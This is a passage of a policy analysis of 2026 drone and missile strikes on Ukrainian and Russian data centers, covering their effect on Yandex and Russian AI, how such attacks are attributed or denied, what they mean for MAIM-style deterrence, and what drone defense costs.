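Utels kept its main network equipment in one of the damaged buildings but had most of its customers back online in about two hours. Pavutyna temporarily lost nearly half of its network. Later that week, Russian strikes destroyed the data center that housed MiroHost and forced Cosmonova to shut one down, which interrupted several television channels' broadcasts. Datagroup kept its services running from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

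Russia's Defense Ministry said the data centers "process and transmit intelligence data" for Ukraine's armed forces. On October 6 it said it had struck the Parkovyi, Ukrtelecom, Giga and Podolskyi data centers to disrupt military logistics and troop control, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026). Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a Ukrainian parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government networks. He has as much reason to play down the damage as the ministry has to exaggerate it, and no independent source has confirmed either account.

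The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, thinks Russia mainly wanted to hurt Ukraine's economy, because its 2026 offensives had failed and the Kremlin was looking for other ways to win. MiroHost's founder also thinks the strikes were meant to disrupt businesses and spread panic. The ministry's publicity fits this explanation better than the military one. On September 27 the ministry posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!", which reads like a joke about civilians losing the internet.

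Ukraine is difficult to cut off altogether. It has thousands of internet providers, so each strike affects only some of them, and it also keeps critical data in allied countries. The Institute for the Study of War expects the strikes to raise prices for customers, because providers have to repair or replace what they lose.

The missile strike on October 19 did the most complete damage. *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports Datagroup's statement that the strike destroyed all the equipment at one of its data centers and left the site beyond repair. The September strike on the same company had only damaged a site. A missile's bigger warhead may explain the difference, although two strikes on one company are a very small sample. Datagroup again served its customers from backup sites, whereas Yandex had lost services after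 drone strikes that did not destroy a whole building.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

On the night of October 7, Ukrainian drones started a fire at Yandex's data center in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, and the company had to shut the site down. On October 9, drones knocked out several modules of Yandex's data center in Kaluga. Two days later they hit the company's data center in Vladimir, which stopped operating completely. Yandex said its remaining infrastructure was unstable and that its cloud platform was in "emergency mode", as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*.

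Firepoint, the Ukrainian company whose FP-1 drones are also used in the campaign against refineries, said it had hit the Yandex data center in Kaluga. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports that the company described the site as Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. As an arms manufacturer, Firepoint has an interest in making such claims, but Yandex confirmed the damage to the modules.

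Yandex's three sites are small by American standards, with a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a ninth of the server power at Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the data centers Ukraine hit in October made up about 11 percent of Russia's total capacity. The figure comes from the newspaper's October 12 article, published two days before the attack on Sberbank, so it probably covers only the Yandex sites. If so, all of Russia's data centers together have about as much capacity as New Carlisle.

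Even so, the strikes disrupted Yandex's email, taxis, food delivery, file storage and payments for users across Russia, and its voice assistant, Alice, stopped working in some homes. Some people said they couldn't get at their money because it was all in Yandex Pay. The company said the funds were safe but couldn't say when everything would work again, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis or food through Yandex's apps.

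Many of the services that failed belonged to other companies. Yandex Cloud rents computing power to about 64,000 customers, and Yandex has not said how many the strikes affected. News sites, a chain of cafes, St. Petersburg's airport and glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes all had problems. Arbitration courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings. Cybersecurity experts noticed that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49 percent of its usual level, and Zelensky said there was less hatred on social media as a result.

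The other two Ukrainian strikes are harder to assess because neither Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, nor VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook, has said much about the damage. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) describes the attack on Balakovo, in the Saratov region, where Sberbank has a data center and AI hub. Four days later Ukraine hit a data center in St. Petersburg that serves VKontakte.

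### Why Yandex was unprepared

Yandex had run drills for an accident that put one of its six data centers out of action. It lost three in four days.

The company needs far more spare capacity to withstand the loss of three of its six sites than the loss of one. Suppose that all six are the same size and share the work equally. If one fails, each of the other five has to do a fifth more work, so every site must normally keep about 17 percent of its capacity free. If three fail, each survivor has to do twice as much work, so every site must normally keep half of its capacity free, which means buying twice as many servers as the company needs from day to day. The real gap was probably wider, since Kaluga was bigger than the others.

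Few companies would pay for that, least of all in Russia, where AI developers were already struggling to get enough chips and electricity. Like Amazon in the Gulf, Yandex had planned for accidents, which seldom hit several sites at once.

The strikes were more disruptive because they came close together. After the strike on Sasovo, Yandex had to move work to its other sites, and drones hit two of those within three days. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) calls the third strike the most serious, although Kaluga was the larger site. This is probably because Yandex had little spare capacity left by then. Two zones of Yandex Cloud were unavailable at the same time, so customers who had copied their work from one to the other could lose both copies.

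Yandex more or less admitted that its usual backup arrangements had failed. It advised cloud customers to consider recovery plans that did not rely only on switching between parts of its own cloud, and it arranged for three competitors to take them in. One of the three, VK Cloud, belongs to the same group as VKontakte, whose data center Ukraine hit a week later. On October 10 Yandex changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes.

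Customers couldn't simply move their data abroad, because Russian policy requires companies to store it in Russia. Air defenses didn't stop the drones at any of the three sites, and it wasn't immediately clear why. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says Russia has too few defenses for its size. The government has since begun discussing how to protect data centers.

### What Yandex restored and what it lost

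On October 9, Yandex said it was very hard to estimate when the equipment would work again (Kommersant, 2026). It had restored its main services by the end of October, according to Karpenko's (2026) article for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,55% данных на «Диске»*.

Stored files took longer to restore. Yandex Disk stores people's photos and documents, like Dropbox. By October 28 users could reach 96 percent of the data on it, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 96% данных на «Диске»* (2026). The figure rose to 99.55 percent on November 19 and 99.99 percent by December 2, when Vedomosti (2026) reported on the recovery.

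Business customers did worse. On November 10 Yandex said that it had restored 97.16 percent of the customer data in Yandex Cloud but could not recover the other 2.84 percent, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes and tens of millions of files.

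Reports differ on what the 2.84 percent is a share of. Meduza treats it as a share of all customer data in Yandex Cloud, while The Moscow Times writes that it is a share of the data that the strikes affected, which would make the loss smaller. Yandex's wording is closer to Meduza's version. In either case the figure is an average, and a company with no backup could have lost all its data.

Many of those customers could have avoided the loss by copying their data to another site, which costs far less than keeping spare servers ready to run a business from there. Yandex has now switched backups on by default, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026).

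Oraz Durdyev, who heads a Russian association of digital platforms, said in mid-October that Yandex and Sberbank had recovered quickly because they kept synchronized copies of their data in different places, Vesti reported. He represents the industry, and the main Yandex services were not fully back until about two weeks later. But he is right that the outcome was much better than the first reports suggested. Amazon's regions in the UAE and Bahrain had not fully recovered after more than six months. Yandex probably had a stronger reason to hurry, since Russia is its main market and it still had three undamaged data centers there, whereas Amazon could send its Gulf customers to other countries.

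Restoring a service is also easier than restoring the capacity behind it. Experts told Kommersant that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months, and Radio Svoboda (2026), the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reported that deliveries could take up to half a year. Six months would run until April 2027, so nobody can check the estimate yet. In late October, Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year, which suggests it expected the strikes to cost it a meaningful amount of money.

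### The condition of Yandex's supercomputers

Ukraine hit the sites of all three of Yandex's supercomputers. Chervonenkis, the most powerful supercomputer that any Russian organization has publicly disclosed, was in Sasovo with Lyapunov, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. Yandex said nothing about their condition for more than two weeks.

The science publication T-invariant asked four computing specialists what had probably happened. All four were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had been seriously damaged, according to the translation in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026).

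The specialists argued that smoke could have covered the supercomputers' circuit boards with soot even if the fire never reached them, because Yandex cools its data centers mostly with filtered outside air. Soot conducts electricity and can cause short circuits, and other products of a fire corrode metal. That summer Yandex had started introducing liquid cooling, which gives better protection, but the specialists doubted that it had finished.

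They thought cleaning the machines could take months. Replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because the chips are in short supply. T-invariant concluded that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November.

On October 26 Yandex said that none of its three supercomputers had been damaged. It had removed them from their old locations and was setting them up at new ones, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex also told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the machines were independent clusters and would go to different sites.

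The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and no outsider seems to have inspected the machines. The specialists reasoned from the design of the buildings. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on how far the smoke traveled and how well the filters worked, which they could not have known. Yandex knows, but it has customers and investors to reassure. Its later admission that it had lost customers' data makes its account only slightly more credible, because the customers would have noticed the loss anyway.

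Yandex is probably right that the machines mostly survived. It would have little reason to move three wrecked supercomputers to new data centers and announce that they would go on training language models, since it would soon have to explain why they weren't. However, "undamaged" could describe racks that didn't burn but still needed cleaning or new parts.

Yandex's three supercomputers were still offline on October 26, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). By then, the two in Sasovo had been down for 18 days and the one in Vladimir for 15. The strikes therefore put every supercomputer Yandex has out of use for at least two weeks, even if the company's account is completely accurate. Anadolu Agency's *Yandex saldırılarda zarar görmeyen üç süper bilgisayarını taşımaya başladı* (2026) adds that Yandex gave no date for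 finishing the move. Moving and reconnecting thousands of parts could easily add weeks or months.

### Estimates of the setback to Russian AI

Several early estimates put the repair time in years. ABC News reported on October 22 that most experts expected repairs to take "months, if not years". Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, said the strikes had set Russia far behind in the AI race.

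The recovery since then has made the longest estimates look doubtful. Yandex restored its main services in about three weeks and nearly all of its users' files in eight. The T-invariant article's estimate of years applied only if the Nvidia chips were ruined, and Yandex says they weren't. Nothing so far has contradicted the estimate of six months for replacing ordinary equipment.

But the return of email and taxis is weak evidence about AI research. Yandex seems to have restored its public services before its supercomputers, which makes sense for a business losing customers every day. A government racing to build superintelligence would probably restore the supercomputers first.

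The largest gap in the evidence is the extent of Sberbank's losses. Sberbank is one of Russia's main AI developers, along with Yandex, and Ukraine hit its AI hub in Balakovo, but nobody has published a reliable account of what it lost. If the chips there burned, the pessimists could still be right about Russia as a whole, even though they were wrong about Yandex.

Whatever the size of the setback, Russia had never been close to the United States or China in AI. The Chervonenkis supercomputer ranked an impressive 19th in the world in 2021, but five years is a long time in this field. Because chips are so hard to replace in Russia, the same attack would probably delay a Russian developer longer than an American one.

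The strikes on Russia were a fairly favorable test of whether drones can hold back an AI project. Russia had few sites, thin air defenses and poor access to chips, and Ukraine hit both leading Russian developers within a week. Even so, outsiders can confirm a delay of only a few weeks. Delaney's estimate of whether MAIM would work counted sabotage as effective if it delayed American AI by at least six months. The strikes may turn out to have delayed Russian AI by that much, but the public evidence doesn't show it.

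Ukraine wasn't trying to stop Russian AI as such. It moved on to Sberbank and VKontakte without waiting to see whether Yandex's supercomputers had survived. An attacker that only wanted to delay a training run might have kept attacking Yandex, just as Ukraine hit some refineries again during repairs.

### Retaliation and deterrence

Zelensky presented the strikes on Yandex as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, adding that Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centers and was still doing so.

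Russia attacked data centers in Kyiv even though it had more to lose from retaliation. Its strikes hit a scattered network of small providers, while Ukraine could reach a handful of sites on which much of the Russian internet depended. After two years of Ukrainian attacks on refineries, Russia also had no reason to doubt that the drones could get there. If the fear of retaliation could protect data centers, it should have protected the ones in Kyiv.

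Perhaps Russian leaders never thought about how exposed Yandex was. Ukraine doesn't seem to have given them a clear warning beforehand that might have deterred them. Or they may have expected Ukraine to hit Russian data centers sooner or later whatever Russia did. That would have been reasonable, because Ukraine was already attacking refineries and online retailers' warehouses, and data centers were an obvious next target.

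Once Russia had started, Ukraine's task changed from deterring it to making it stop. The economist Thomas Schelling called this compellence and thought it was usually harder than deterrence, because the other side has to back down in public. The strikes on Yandex did not make Russia stop, at least at first. On October 11, the day drones shut down the Vladimir site, Russia's Defense Ministry announced new strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026). Eight days later, a missile destroyed Datagroup's building.

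Deterrence by denial worked no better. Ukraine's internet is about as hard to shut down as any in the world, and Ukrainian experts said so publicly in September. That would discourage an attacker who wanted a nationwide blackout, but evidently not one who was content to cause local outages and repair bills.

Deterrence failed in this exchange, but Russia and Ukraine were already at war. Russia was losing refineries every week, so losing some data centers too may have seemed a small additional loss.

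The exchange is also an imperfect model of MAIM, because neither side made any demand about AI. Russia couldn't have saved Yandex's supercomputers by promising to train smaller models. The strikes do show that a country that attacks data centers can expect to lose some of its own. If a state carried out a MAIM threat and the victim retaliated against its data centers, the country with the most computing power within reach of attack would have the most to lose.

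Russia bombed data centers in Kyiv but has not openly attacked the ones in allied European countries where Ukraine keeps some of its critical data. This is probably because those countries belong to NATO or are close to it, and a missile strike there could start a much larger war. Covert attacks may be less risky. Late on September 23, a fire damaged electrical equipment at a ground station in central Poland that helps provide Starlink satellite internet to Ukraine. Antoniuk reports that Polish authorities are investigating possible sabotage but have not publicly named a culprit or established that Russia was involved.

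## Attribution and denial of drone strikes, 2019 to 2026

The fire at the Polish ground station is unusual because nobody has publicly established who caused it or whether it was an attack. In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker claimed responsibility, often on the same day.

Ukraine's SBU claimed Operation Spiderweb on the day it happened. Iran's Fars News Agency announced in March 2026 that the strike on Amazon's site in Bahrain had been deliberate, and nobody seriously doubted who had hit two Amazon sites in the UAE. Russia's Defense Ministry joked publicly about its strikes on Kyiv's data centers four days after they began. When Ukraine hit Yandex's site in Sasovo on October 8, a former head of Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation confirmed the strike on Telegram the same day, before Russian authorities had commented, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua.

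Data center owners were slower to acknowledge the strikes. Yandex announced a power outage in Sasovo without publicly connecting it to a drone, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). In the Gulf, Amazon had taken nearly 36 hours to mention drones. Companies want to reassure their customers, so they may unintentionally help an attacker hide a strike for a day or two, but probably not much longer. Analysts at the news outlet Astra, for example, located the Sasovo fire from eyewitness footage.

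Even when an attacker claims responsibility for a strike, the intended target can be unclear. Yandex's data center in Sasovo stands on the grounds of a factory that supplies machine tools to the Russian defense industry, among other customers, so when Ukraine struck the site, either could have been the target. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir soon made it obvious that Ukraine was targeting data centers.

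All of these attackers were at war and wanted people to see the results, so they had no reason to deny their attacks, but a government that attacked a data center in peacetime would have a strong reason to do so. The best evidence on whether denial would work comes from attacks on other targets.

### What attribution rests on

Investigators start with the wreckage. They can often identify who built a weapon by comparing its engine with known models and tracing its electronic parts through export records, but this doesn't show who launched it. Iran, for example, arms several allied movements, and other countries build near-copies of its Shahed drone.

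Knowing where a weapon was launched helps fill that gap. Its range rules out some launch sites, and the direction it came from rules out others. Governments may also have intercepted messages, satellite images or informants. This intelligence can convince the officials who see it, but they often can't publish it without exposing their sources, so everyone else has to decide whether to trust the officials.

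Motive is the weakest evidence of who launched a strike, because several governments may want the same target destroyed. Motive would still narrow the list of suspects considerably after a strike on a leading AI campus.

The evidence would also depend on where the campus was. If a drone hit a data center in the Gulf, investigators could compare its flight path with a map. Drones of the Shahed class can't reach Indiana from Russia or China, so the launch site would probably be nearby and wouldn't identify the country responsible. Investigators would have to find the people involved, which is slower and closer to what German police have done since the Nord Stream explosions.

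### The attack on Abqaiq, 2019

On September 14, 2019, more than 20 drones and missiles hit the world's largest oil processing plant, at Abqaiq in eastern Saudi Arabia. Others hit the Khurais oil field. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Saudi Oil Facilities*, the attack temporarily stopped 5.7 million barrels a day of production, more than half of Saudi output and about 5 percent of the world's supply. Oil prices rose about 14 percent by the end of the next trading day.

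The Houthis, a Yemeni movement armed by Iran and then fighting Saudi Arabia, quickly claimed the attack. Iran denied involvement. *Attribution, Intent, and Response in the Abqaiq Attack* (Kagan, 2019) reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Iran almost at once. Four days after the attack, Saudi Arabia said that the debris was of Iranian origin but did not accuse Iran of launching the weapons. After nine days, France, Germany and Britain said that Iran was responsible and that there was "no other plausible explanation" (UK government, *Joint statement by the heads of state and government*, 2019).

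The United Nations reached its conclusion later, in January 2020, when its sanctions monitors said in a confidential report that the Houthis had not launched the attack, according to Reuters' *U.N. investigators find Yemen's Houthis did not carry out Saudi oil attack* (2020). According to the research organization Crisis Group, the monitors found that the weapons did not have the range to come from Houthi territory and had approached both sites from a northerly direction, while Yemen lies to the south.

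In June 2020, more than nine months after the attack, the UN Secretariat announced its own findings on the weapons used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. It had matched engines and other components to known Iranian models, and had established that companies had exported some of the parts to Iran in 2016 and 2018. It concluded that the weapons, or parts of them, were "of Iranian origin", according to the United Nations' *Non-Proliferation Agreement Remains Best Way*. The finding did not identify who fired them. Russia replied that the report lacked evidence and that the Secretariat had no mandate to investigate. Crisis Group reports that Iran's foreign minister said the United States had coerced the Secretariat into relying on forged documents.

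Iran's punishment was fairly mild for an attack of that size. Within a week the United States put new sanctions on Iran's central bank and announced it would send more troops to Saudi Arabia. It also carried out a secret cyber operation against Iran, according to Reuters' *US launched cyberstrike on Iran after attack on Saudi oil facilities*. President Trump did not order airstrikes. He said restraint "shows far more strength" and that he wanted to avoid an all-out war (Baldor, 2019, *Trump Lays Out Bank Sanctions on Iran*).

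Kagan thinks the denial helped save Iran from something worse. He argues that the Houthi claim got Westerners debating Saudi Arabia's conduct in Yemen when they should have been discussing Iran. He considers the question of Houthi responsibility mostly a distraction, because the Houthis could only have carried out the attack with enormous Iranian help. He was writing to urge military strikes on Iranian forces, so it suited him to blame confusion for the lack of them. But the American government doesn't seem to have been confused. It blamed Iran from the start, and Trump's stated reason for holding back was the danger of war. The denial probably made restraint easier to defend, but it doesn't seem to have caused it.

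The denial may also have weakened Iran's bargaining position, since Iran could hardly demand concessions for stopping attacks that it said it had nothing to do with. Kagan guesses that Iran wanted relief from American sanctions, among other things, though he admits nobody can confirm this. Iran instead got new sanctions six days later.

### The Nord Stream sabotage, 2022

The Nord Stream pipelines were built to carry Russian gas under the Baltic Sea to Germany. On September 26, 2022, explosions destroyed three of the four pipes. No group claimed responsibility, according to the German broadcaster DW. Divers planted the explosives without using drones, but the case shows how a country at peace investigates major sabotage and deals with the suspects.

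Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out much of the evidence in December 2025, when it ruled on whether to keep a suspect in custody (Bundesgerichtshof, *StB 60/25*, 2025). Investigators believe that seven people sailed to the site in a chartered yacht. In January 2023 police found traces of two military explosives on board, and the same two were on metal recovered from the seabed. A transport operator testified that an employee had driven several people from the yacht to Ukraine. Polish border records show that one of them presented a passport in a false name. An expert concluded that the passport photograph almost certainly showed the suspect, whom the court describes as an officer in a Ukrainian special forces unit.

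The court also thought it highly probable that a foreign state had directed the operation, citing the type of explosive, the professionalism of the crew and the political aim of cutting off Russian gas. The standard at that stage was strong suspicion, which is lower than proof.

Police arrested the Nord Stream suspect in Italy in August 2025, almost three years after the explosions, and prosecutors charged him in July 2026. The prosecutors believe that Ukrainian state bodies ordered the attack and that six other members of the military took part, according to Ford's *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors* (2026). The suspect's trial opened in Hamburg on October 14, and witnesses were still reconstructing the yacht's route in mid-November, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Nordstream-Prozess* (2026). A verdict could take years, according to Meduza's *Germany has stood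 by Ukraine throughout Russia's invasion* (2026).

The suspect and Ukraine both deny involvement, and Ukraine's prosecutor general has proposed a joint investigation with Germany (Taha, 2026, *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*). Not all of Germany's allies find its evidence convincing. In 2025 a Warsaw court refused to extradite another suspect, saying there was too little to link him to the Nord Stream sabotage. Croatian police arrested him the following year on the same German warrant.

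Ukraine has faced very few consequences so far. Germany is still its biggest supporter, although Clemens Fischer, an international law expert, told the broadcaster ARD that unconditional support would become very difficult if the court found that the Ukrainian government was involved. The German government doesn't seem eager to discuss the matter. *Nord Stream on Trial* (Teige, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the government cited confidentiality when it declined to tell parliament how it had followed up a Ukrainian request for legal assistance in the case.

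Germany has two reasons to be lenient that are unrelated to the quality of the evidence. It wants Ukraine to survive the war, and it lost less than it might have because Russia had cut off the gas in August, weeks before the explosions, according to ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026). The United States would have neither reason if it suspected China of destroying a working AI campus.

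Governments can disown an operation more easily than the people who carry it out can. Officials acting for a foreign state normally have immunity from prosecution, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled that that immunity doesn't cover covert acts of violence that infringe another country's sovereignty, including sabotage. The suspect's lawyers had argued that the explosions were obviously the work of a state, which Ukraine denies. In October 2026 they argued that Ukrainian secrecy law prevented him from defending himself, and the Hamburg court rejected that argument too. Anyone whom a government recruited to sabotage a foreign data center could end up in the same position.

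An AI race between two countries could be over within four years, before a court established who had sabotaged one of them. Governments don't have to wait for a court before assigning blame. Western leaders blamed Iran for the Abqaiq attack based on intelligence and common sense.

### Drone flights over Europe, 2025

On September 22, 2025, drone sightings closed Copenhagen Airport for about four hours. More reports followed that autumn from Danish military bases and from airports and bases in Germany and Belgium. Danish Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the Copenhagen flights the most serious attack yet on the country's critical infrastructure and said she could not rule out Russia, which denied involvement. By the end of that autumn, Danish authorities had not publicly established who flew the drones, and some of the sightings across Europe were probably ordinary aircraft or lights.

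As a result, airlines canceled flights, Denmark banned civilian drones for several days around a European summit, and European governments discussed spending a lot more on drone defenses.

Staying anonymous would be harder after a real strike than it was after these flights. A drone that explodes on a data center, unlike one that flies away, leaves wreckage and damage to examine, and the victim has a much stronger reason to investigate. But if Russia was behind the flights and wanted Denmark to change its policy, its complete anonymity left Denmark with no way to be sure of either.

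### Unknown, unproven and unacknowledged attackers

"Deniability" covers at least three situations, and they protect an attacker to different degrees.

The drone operator in Copenhagen was unknown. Danish officials had a suspicion but no public evidence, so they could not retaliate without risking a serious mistake. Few attackers could count on the same uncertainty to protect them from retaliation after a strike that did real damage.

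The attacker in the Nord Stream case may be known, but its responsibility is unproven. German prosecutors believe they know which state gave the order, but the defendant disputes the evidence, and a Polish court found the evidence against another suspect too weak. An attacker in this position benefits from disagreement among the victim's allies, who may not join in sanctions.

Nearly every major government knew who had attacked Abqaiq, but the attacker never admitted it. The historians Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, call this "implausible deniability". Covert action was traditionally supposed to be plausibly deniable, with the sponsor's role hidden. The historians argue that this was never very realistic and that new technology and media have made it less so, but that leaders use covert action anyway and exploit the ambiguity. Cormac and Aldrich therefore propose to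 define covert action as "unacknowledged interference in the affairs of others", which doesn't require anyone to be fooled.

De Buchet (2025) applies the distinction to Russia in *Crisis of Secrecy*. She argues that better attribution has helped NATO countries respond together, and that the Kremlin has adapted by carrying out physical operations that others can identify but it never acknowledges.

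A denial can be useful even if nobody believes it. The political scientist Austin Carson offers an explanation in *Secret Wars*, a book about foreign interventions from the Spanish Civil War to Iraq. During the Korean War, for example, Soviet and American pilots fought each other in the air. Rival powers often knew what the other side was doing, according to Lawfare's review, and helped to keep it quiet so that the war wouldn't grow. An open attack puts a government under pressure to retaliate, but if the attacker denies responsibility, the government can pretend not to know who did it.

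The effect of a denial depends on whether other governments want to respond. Trump did not want a war with Iran, and Germany did not want to abandon Ukraine. But when the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, Russia's denial made no difference because Britain and its allies had decided to respond. Within a month, more than 20 countries had expelled over a hundred Russian diplomats.

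A state that bombed an AI campus and denied responsibility might therefore escape military retaliation, but that would depend on the victim. An attack on a campus in Indiana would hit the United States itself, rather than an American ally as the attack on Abqaiq did. A president who believed that China was responsible would find it much harder not to retaliate, especially if the strike killed people. China therefore couldn't assume, when deciding whether to attack, that a denial would protect it.

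### Secrecy and deterrence

Secrecy can help an attacker get away with a strike, but it weakens deterrence, which is how MAIM is supposed to make strikes unnecessary. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, believes it and knows how to avoid it.

An open threat would also make any later denial hard to believe. If China had warned the United States that it would not tolerate fully automated AI research, and a campus doing that research then burned down, people would blame China before investigators had examined the wreckage.

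One reply is that governments can send the message privately, through diplomats or spies, or with a small covert attack that needs no explanation. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that secret action can send a rival a message, contrary to the common view. Their examples include President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia, which was hidden from the American public but obvious to the communists being bombed.

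This argument works well for the lower steps of the MAIM ladder but much less well for drones. If hackers spoiled a training run, the developer and its government might be the only others who knew, and both governments could keep quiet while they negotiated. Explosions at a large data center would be on social media within minutes, and the owner would have to explain the outage to its customers. The victim's government couldn't keep the attack secret, so it would face the public pressure that secrecy is meant to avoid.

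Carson says in an interview with E-International Relations that such silence probably also creates a moral hazard, because a state that is confident nobody will expose it may be more willing to intervene. Private signals could therefore make sabotage safer for the attacker and more common, contrary to the purpose of a deterrence scheme.

American officials have sometimes gone beyond private signals. The cyber operation after Abqaiq was secret, but two officials told Reuters about it. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) interprets disclosures like this as deliberate signals. The article explains that an open declaration carries more weight because the government loses credibility if it backs away. The other side knows that a government can drop a private warning without that loss.

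Another reply, from Hendrycks and Khoja, is that general suspicion is enough, because a developer who expects an attack will worry even if it can't name the attacker.

But deterrence also includes a promise not to attack if the other side holds back, and an anonymous attacker can't make that promise. If the United States slowed its AI research after a strike nobody had admitted to, it would have no assurance that the strikes would stop. General suspicion is therefore more likely to lead it to protect its data centers than to slow its research, much as European governments reacted to the drone flights by buying defenses.

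A state could also keep quiet about its intentions but display its weapons. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in *International Security*, examines when countries reveal a secret military capability to gain political advantage and when they hide it to keep it effective in war. Countries are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it with a similar one and if their rival can do little to counter it.

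A state can usually reveal that it has long-range drones without losing the ability to use them. Iran, Russia and Ukraine are already known to have them, and a factory can make more. Revealing drones hidden inside a rival's country is much riskier, since a search could remove them and preparing more might take another year and a half. A target as far away as Indiana is out of range of the drones a state could safely reveal, so an attack would depend on drones hidden nearby, which the state would have to keep secret.

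## Air defense and stronger buildings since the 2026 strikes

Data center owners used to worry mainly about burglars, spies and power cuts. Since the 2026 strikes, many also worry about air attacks, and governments have to decide how much of the defense to leave to the owners.

Defense against drones has four stages: detecting the drone, identifying it as a threat, intercepting it and, if that fails, limiting the damage to the building. Owners can do a lot to improve detection and strengthen the building, but identification and interception depend mostly on the law and on who has the weapons.

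### Detection and identification

Owners can use radar, cameras, infrared sensors and microphones to look for drones, or monitor the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. Radio detection can reveal a drone's position, speed, altitude and battery level. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, call this method critically important to the owners of major sites. They wrote on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby.

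Radio detection is also the method with the most uncertain legal status. In July 2026 the US government published a rule with examples of sensors that need no special authority, and radio detectors were not among them. Crenshaw and Roberti fear that listening to a drone's signals could count as wiretapping, even if it reveals only the drone's location. Radio detectors also can't detect a drone that isn't transmitting.

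In May the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed letting operators of fixed sites request restrictions on nearby drone flights (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants would have to be able to receive Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone. Crenshaw and Roberti point out that people planning an attack are the least likely to broadcast it.

In 2016, Congress ordered the FAA to create a system for requesting drone flight restrictions over places such as refineries, chemical plants and amusement parks. The FAA's *Restricting Drones Near Critical Infrastructure Sites* (2026) lists communications and the defense industry among the eligible sectors, so some data centers could probably apply. According to a law firm's summary, Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026), the restrictions would not physically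 stop a drone or allow a site's owner to interfere with one. But if law-abiding pilots stayed away, guards would have fewer drones to check, which could make a threatening one easier to identify.

Identifying hostile drones is difficult mainly in peacetime, when many civilian drones are also flying, and an attack under MAIM would come in peacetime. Ukraine closed its skies to civilian aircraft in 2022, so a large unknown drone there is almost certainly military. The United States had more than a million registered drones by the end of 2024, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). By June 20, nine days into the 2026 World Cup, federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone flights into restricted airspace around American venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). Guards who treated every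 such flight as an attack would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

### The cost of interception

Defenders can jam a drone's signals, take over its controls, or destroy it with gunfire, a missile, a laser or another drone. The same jamming equipment can stop many drones, but it works on fewer types than it used to. In June, US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that physical force was the only way to bring down drones controlled through fiber-optic cables, according to IANS's *US seeks new powers to stop drone threats* (2026). He added that using force raised problems of aviation safety and collateral damage. If guards shoot down a drone directly above a data center, it may still fall on the building.

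The price of an interception varies widely with the weapon. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much as a $35,000 Shahed. An interceptor drone, which rams the attacker or explodes next to it, costs a few thousand dollars.

Interception rates also make a big difference. Soliman estimated that defenders in the Gulf had intercepted about 95 percent of Iran's drones through early May 2026. In Ukraine, defenders can often shoot down as many as 80 percent of a wave of Shaheds. Such figures usually depend on the defenders' own counts, and defenders have a reason to overstate their success. The table below compares the costs if these figures are roughly right. It assumes that one interceptor is enough for each drone and that an interceptor drone costs $3,000.

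| | Gulf | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drones stopped | 95 percent | 80 percent |
| Drones launched for each one that arrives | 20 | 5 |
| Attacker's cost for each arrival | $700,000 | $175,000 |
| Defender's cost with Patriot missiles | $76 million | $16 million |
| Defender's cost with interceptor drones | $57,000 | $12,000 |

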